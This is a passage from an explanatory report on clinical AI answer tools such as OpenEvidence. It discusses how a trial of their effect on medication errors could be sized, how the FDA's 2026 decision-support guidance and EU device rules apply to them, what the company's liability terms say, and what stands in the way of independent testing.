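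A trial would be large but feasible. Suppose 2% of patients suffer a serious medication error, and a product cuts this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ around an average rate $p$, researchers need roughly this many patients in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.0175 \times 0.9825}{0.005^2} \approx 11{,}000$$

The real number would be higher, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, but a health system with thousands of doctors could still enrol enough patients quickly. Many US hospitals may soon connect OpenEvidence to their electronic records, now that the company offers this for free. They could switch it on in randomly chosen clinics first and compare prescribing errors and admissions with those in the clinics still waiting.

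*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial of 92 practising physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. Researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4, a general-purpose model, along with their usual resources, or to use only their usual resources. The physicians answered written cases, so the trial could not measure patients' health, but the same comparison would work in a clinic.

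### The US exemption for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software intended for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions, the last of which resembles the argument about citations.

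The table applies the conditions to two uses of a product. In one, a doctor asks what dose of apixaban suits adults over 80 with kidney disease and gets a cited answer. In the other, the product reads an 82-year-old patient's record and recommends a dose.

| Condition | General cited answer | Recommendation from the patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| The software is not intended to analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Met | Met if it uses only written results, such as a single kidney test |
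| It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information | Met | Met |
| It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Met | Doubtful if it gives one specific instruction |
| It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it | Probably met if the sources are identifiable and the decision isn't urgent | Met only if the professional can also see how the product applied the evidence to this patient |

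The final condition concerns what the software is *intended* to do, so a product could satisfy the law even if hardly anyone opened its citations. A company doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the sources, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can.

#### The 2026 guidance

The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The FDA revised it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describes the guidance as helpful in places but not a fundamental deregulation.

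The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that recommends a single treatment. Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to fall outside the device rules. The FDA still holds that a specific instruction doesn't meet the condition about supporting recommendations, but it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software that recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban might qualify if the patient clearly meets the label's criteria for that dose. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so a company can't be sure its software qualifies.

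The FDA holds that software intended for time-critical decisions fails the condition about independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for one. It also expects automation bias to be worse when a doctor has to act fast. But a product's status depends on its intended use, so a doctor in an emergency department can still use one sold for unhurried questions. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical" either.

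Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, lists what the FDA recommends showing the professional:

- the intended users and patients, and the medical information the software needs
- a plain-language account of how it produces recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing or unexpected

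For the 82-year-old, the product would need to show the age, weight and kidney result it used, and warn the doctor if the record contained no recent weight. The doctor could not learn any of this from a list of references alone. OpenEvidence has published little about how it selects and weighs articles, though the FDA lets companies satisfy the condition in other ways.

Two of the FDA's examples suggest that paywalls could affect whether software qualifies for the exemption. In one, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of studies qualifies partly because it clearly identifies the full reports it relies on. In the other, software that ranks treatments for depression in much the same way is a device, partly because "The full report of the clinical studies being relied upon is not made available". It is unclear which example applies to a link that leads to a paywall, since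 the link identifies the report but the doctor can't read it.

Covington also criticises the FDA for leaving out generative AI. The transcript mentions "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a company might have to describe, but the guidance doesn't explain how the conditions apply to a chatbot for clinicians. A conventional program might be intended for one task, such as choosing an antibiotic, whereas OpenEvidence accepts almost any medical question, so a doctor can ask for background reading and then for a specific patient's treatment. The American Medical Association has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, which would at least separate those two uses.

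#### Europe

The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that only searches a library is generally not a device, but software that supplies information for decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment usually is one, and most of it needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. British guidance also treats plain reference information more leniently than software that applies automated reasoning to a patient's details. Stenlund reports that OpenEvidence has withdrawn from both markets, but the withdrawal doesn't show that device rules were the reason.

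### Who is liable for a wrong answer

OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025), last updated on 6 May of that year, make clinicians "solely responsible for evaluating the information" and for how they use it in treatment decisions. The company provides its content "as is" and does not guarantee that it is accurate or complete. It caps its total liability at $100 and requires users to bring any claim within a year. Users also agree to cover the company's legal costs and settlements if their use of the product leads to a claim.

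Suppose the 82-year-old is harmed and sues both the doctor and OpenEvidence. The $100 cap may not bind the patient, who never agreed to the terms. But the doctor did, so the company could try to recover its costs from the doctor. Courts don't always enforce such clauses, and the terms themselves apply only as far as the law allows. Hospitals that sign their own contracts may get better terms. The American Medical Association has called for clear accountability for clinical AI.

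The terms also fit poorly with how doctors use the product. Under the terms, the product is educational and not meant to recommend a particular therapy, yet treatment and management is the largest category of queries. The terms also include a warning, accurate given the omissions in NOHARM, that the content does not cover all precautions, side effects and interactions. But a doctor who asks whether a drug is safe for a patient will expect the answer to include the important ones.

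Doctors can reasonably be held responsible for decisions they can check, but much less so when the article is behind a paywall or the error is an omission. In those cases, the company is better placed to find the problem because it can test thousands of answers at once.

### Obstacles to outside testing

If individual clinicians can't check every answer, independent testers could check a large sample on their behalf. Several of OpenEvidence's rules make this difficult.

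Full access generally requires a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that the US government gives to health care providers. Medical students can log in through their schools, but librarians, who are trained to evaluate searches and sources, usually have no NPI. Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian quoted on UBC Wiki, writes that without an NPI she had no access. She could not assess the product's sources or the precision of its search, or help clinicians find the full text of the articles it cites. A safety check shouldn't depend on knowing someone with a login, though the rule doesn't keep every librarian out. Martyniuk and McNeil, librarians in Toronto, tested the product in 2026.

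People who do get access are limited in how they can test the product. The OpenEvidence terms prohibit searching it with scripts, bots or similar tools, or accessing it other than through the company's interface. To run all 1,100 NOHARM tasks, a researcher would have to type them in, which would take about 37 hours at two minutes each. The terms also restrict copying and distributing the content, which could discourage researchers from publishing the answers for others to re-score.

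Programmatic access is faster but requires OpenEvidence's approval. The company's *API Terms of Service* (2024) cover such access for businesses and developers, and the NOHARM team and Feng and colleagues both used this kind of access. But because OpenEvidence decides who gets it, the company also has some control over who tests its product.

Even a well-designed test is hard to repeat, because OpenEvidence can change its service at any time without notice and doesn't number its versions. If a second team gets different results, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the product changed. Releasing all the questions from the *Nature Medicine* study would not have made its OpenEvidence results reproducible.

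The companies could cheaply remove most of these obstacles by numbering each version and showing the number on every answer, keeping old versions available to researchers for a year, and offering free programmatic access to any qualified team without first approving its study. Drug companies have to let regulators inspect their trial data before they can sell a drug. Companies whose search products are exempt from device regulation face no such requirement, so outside testing is one of the few ways to find out how often the products' answers are wrong.
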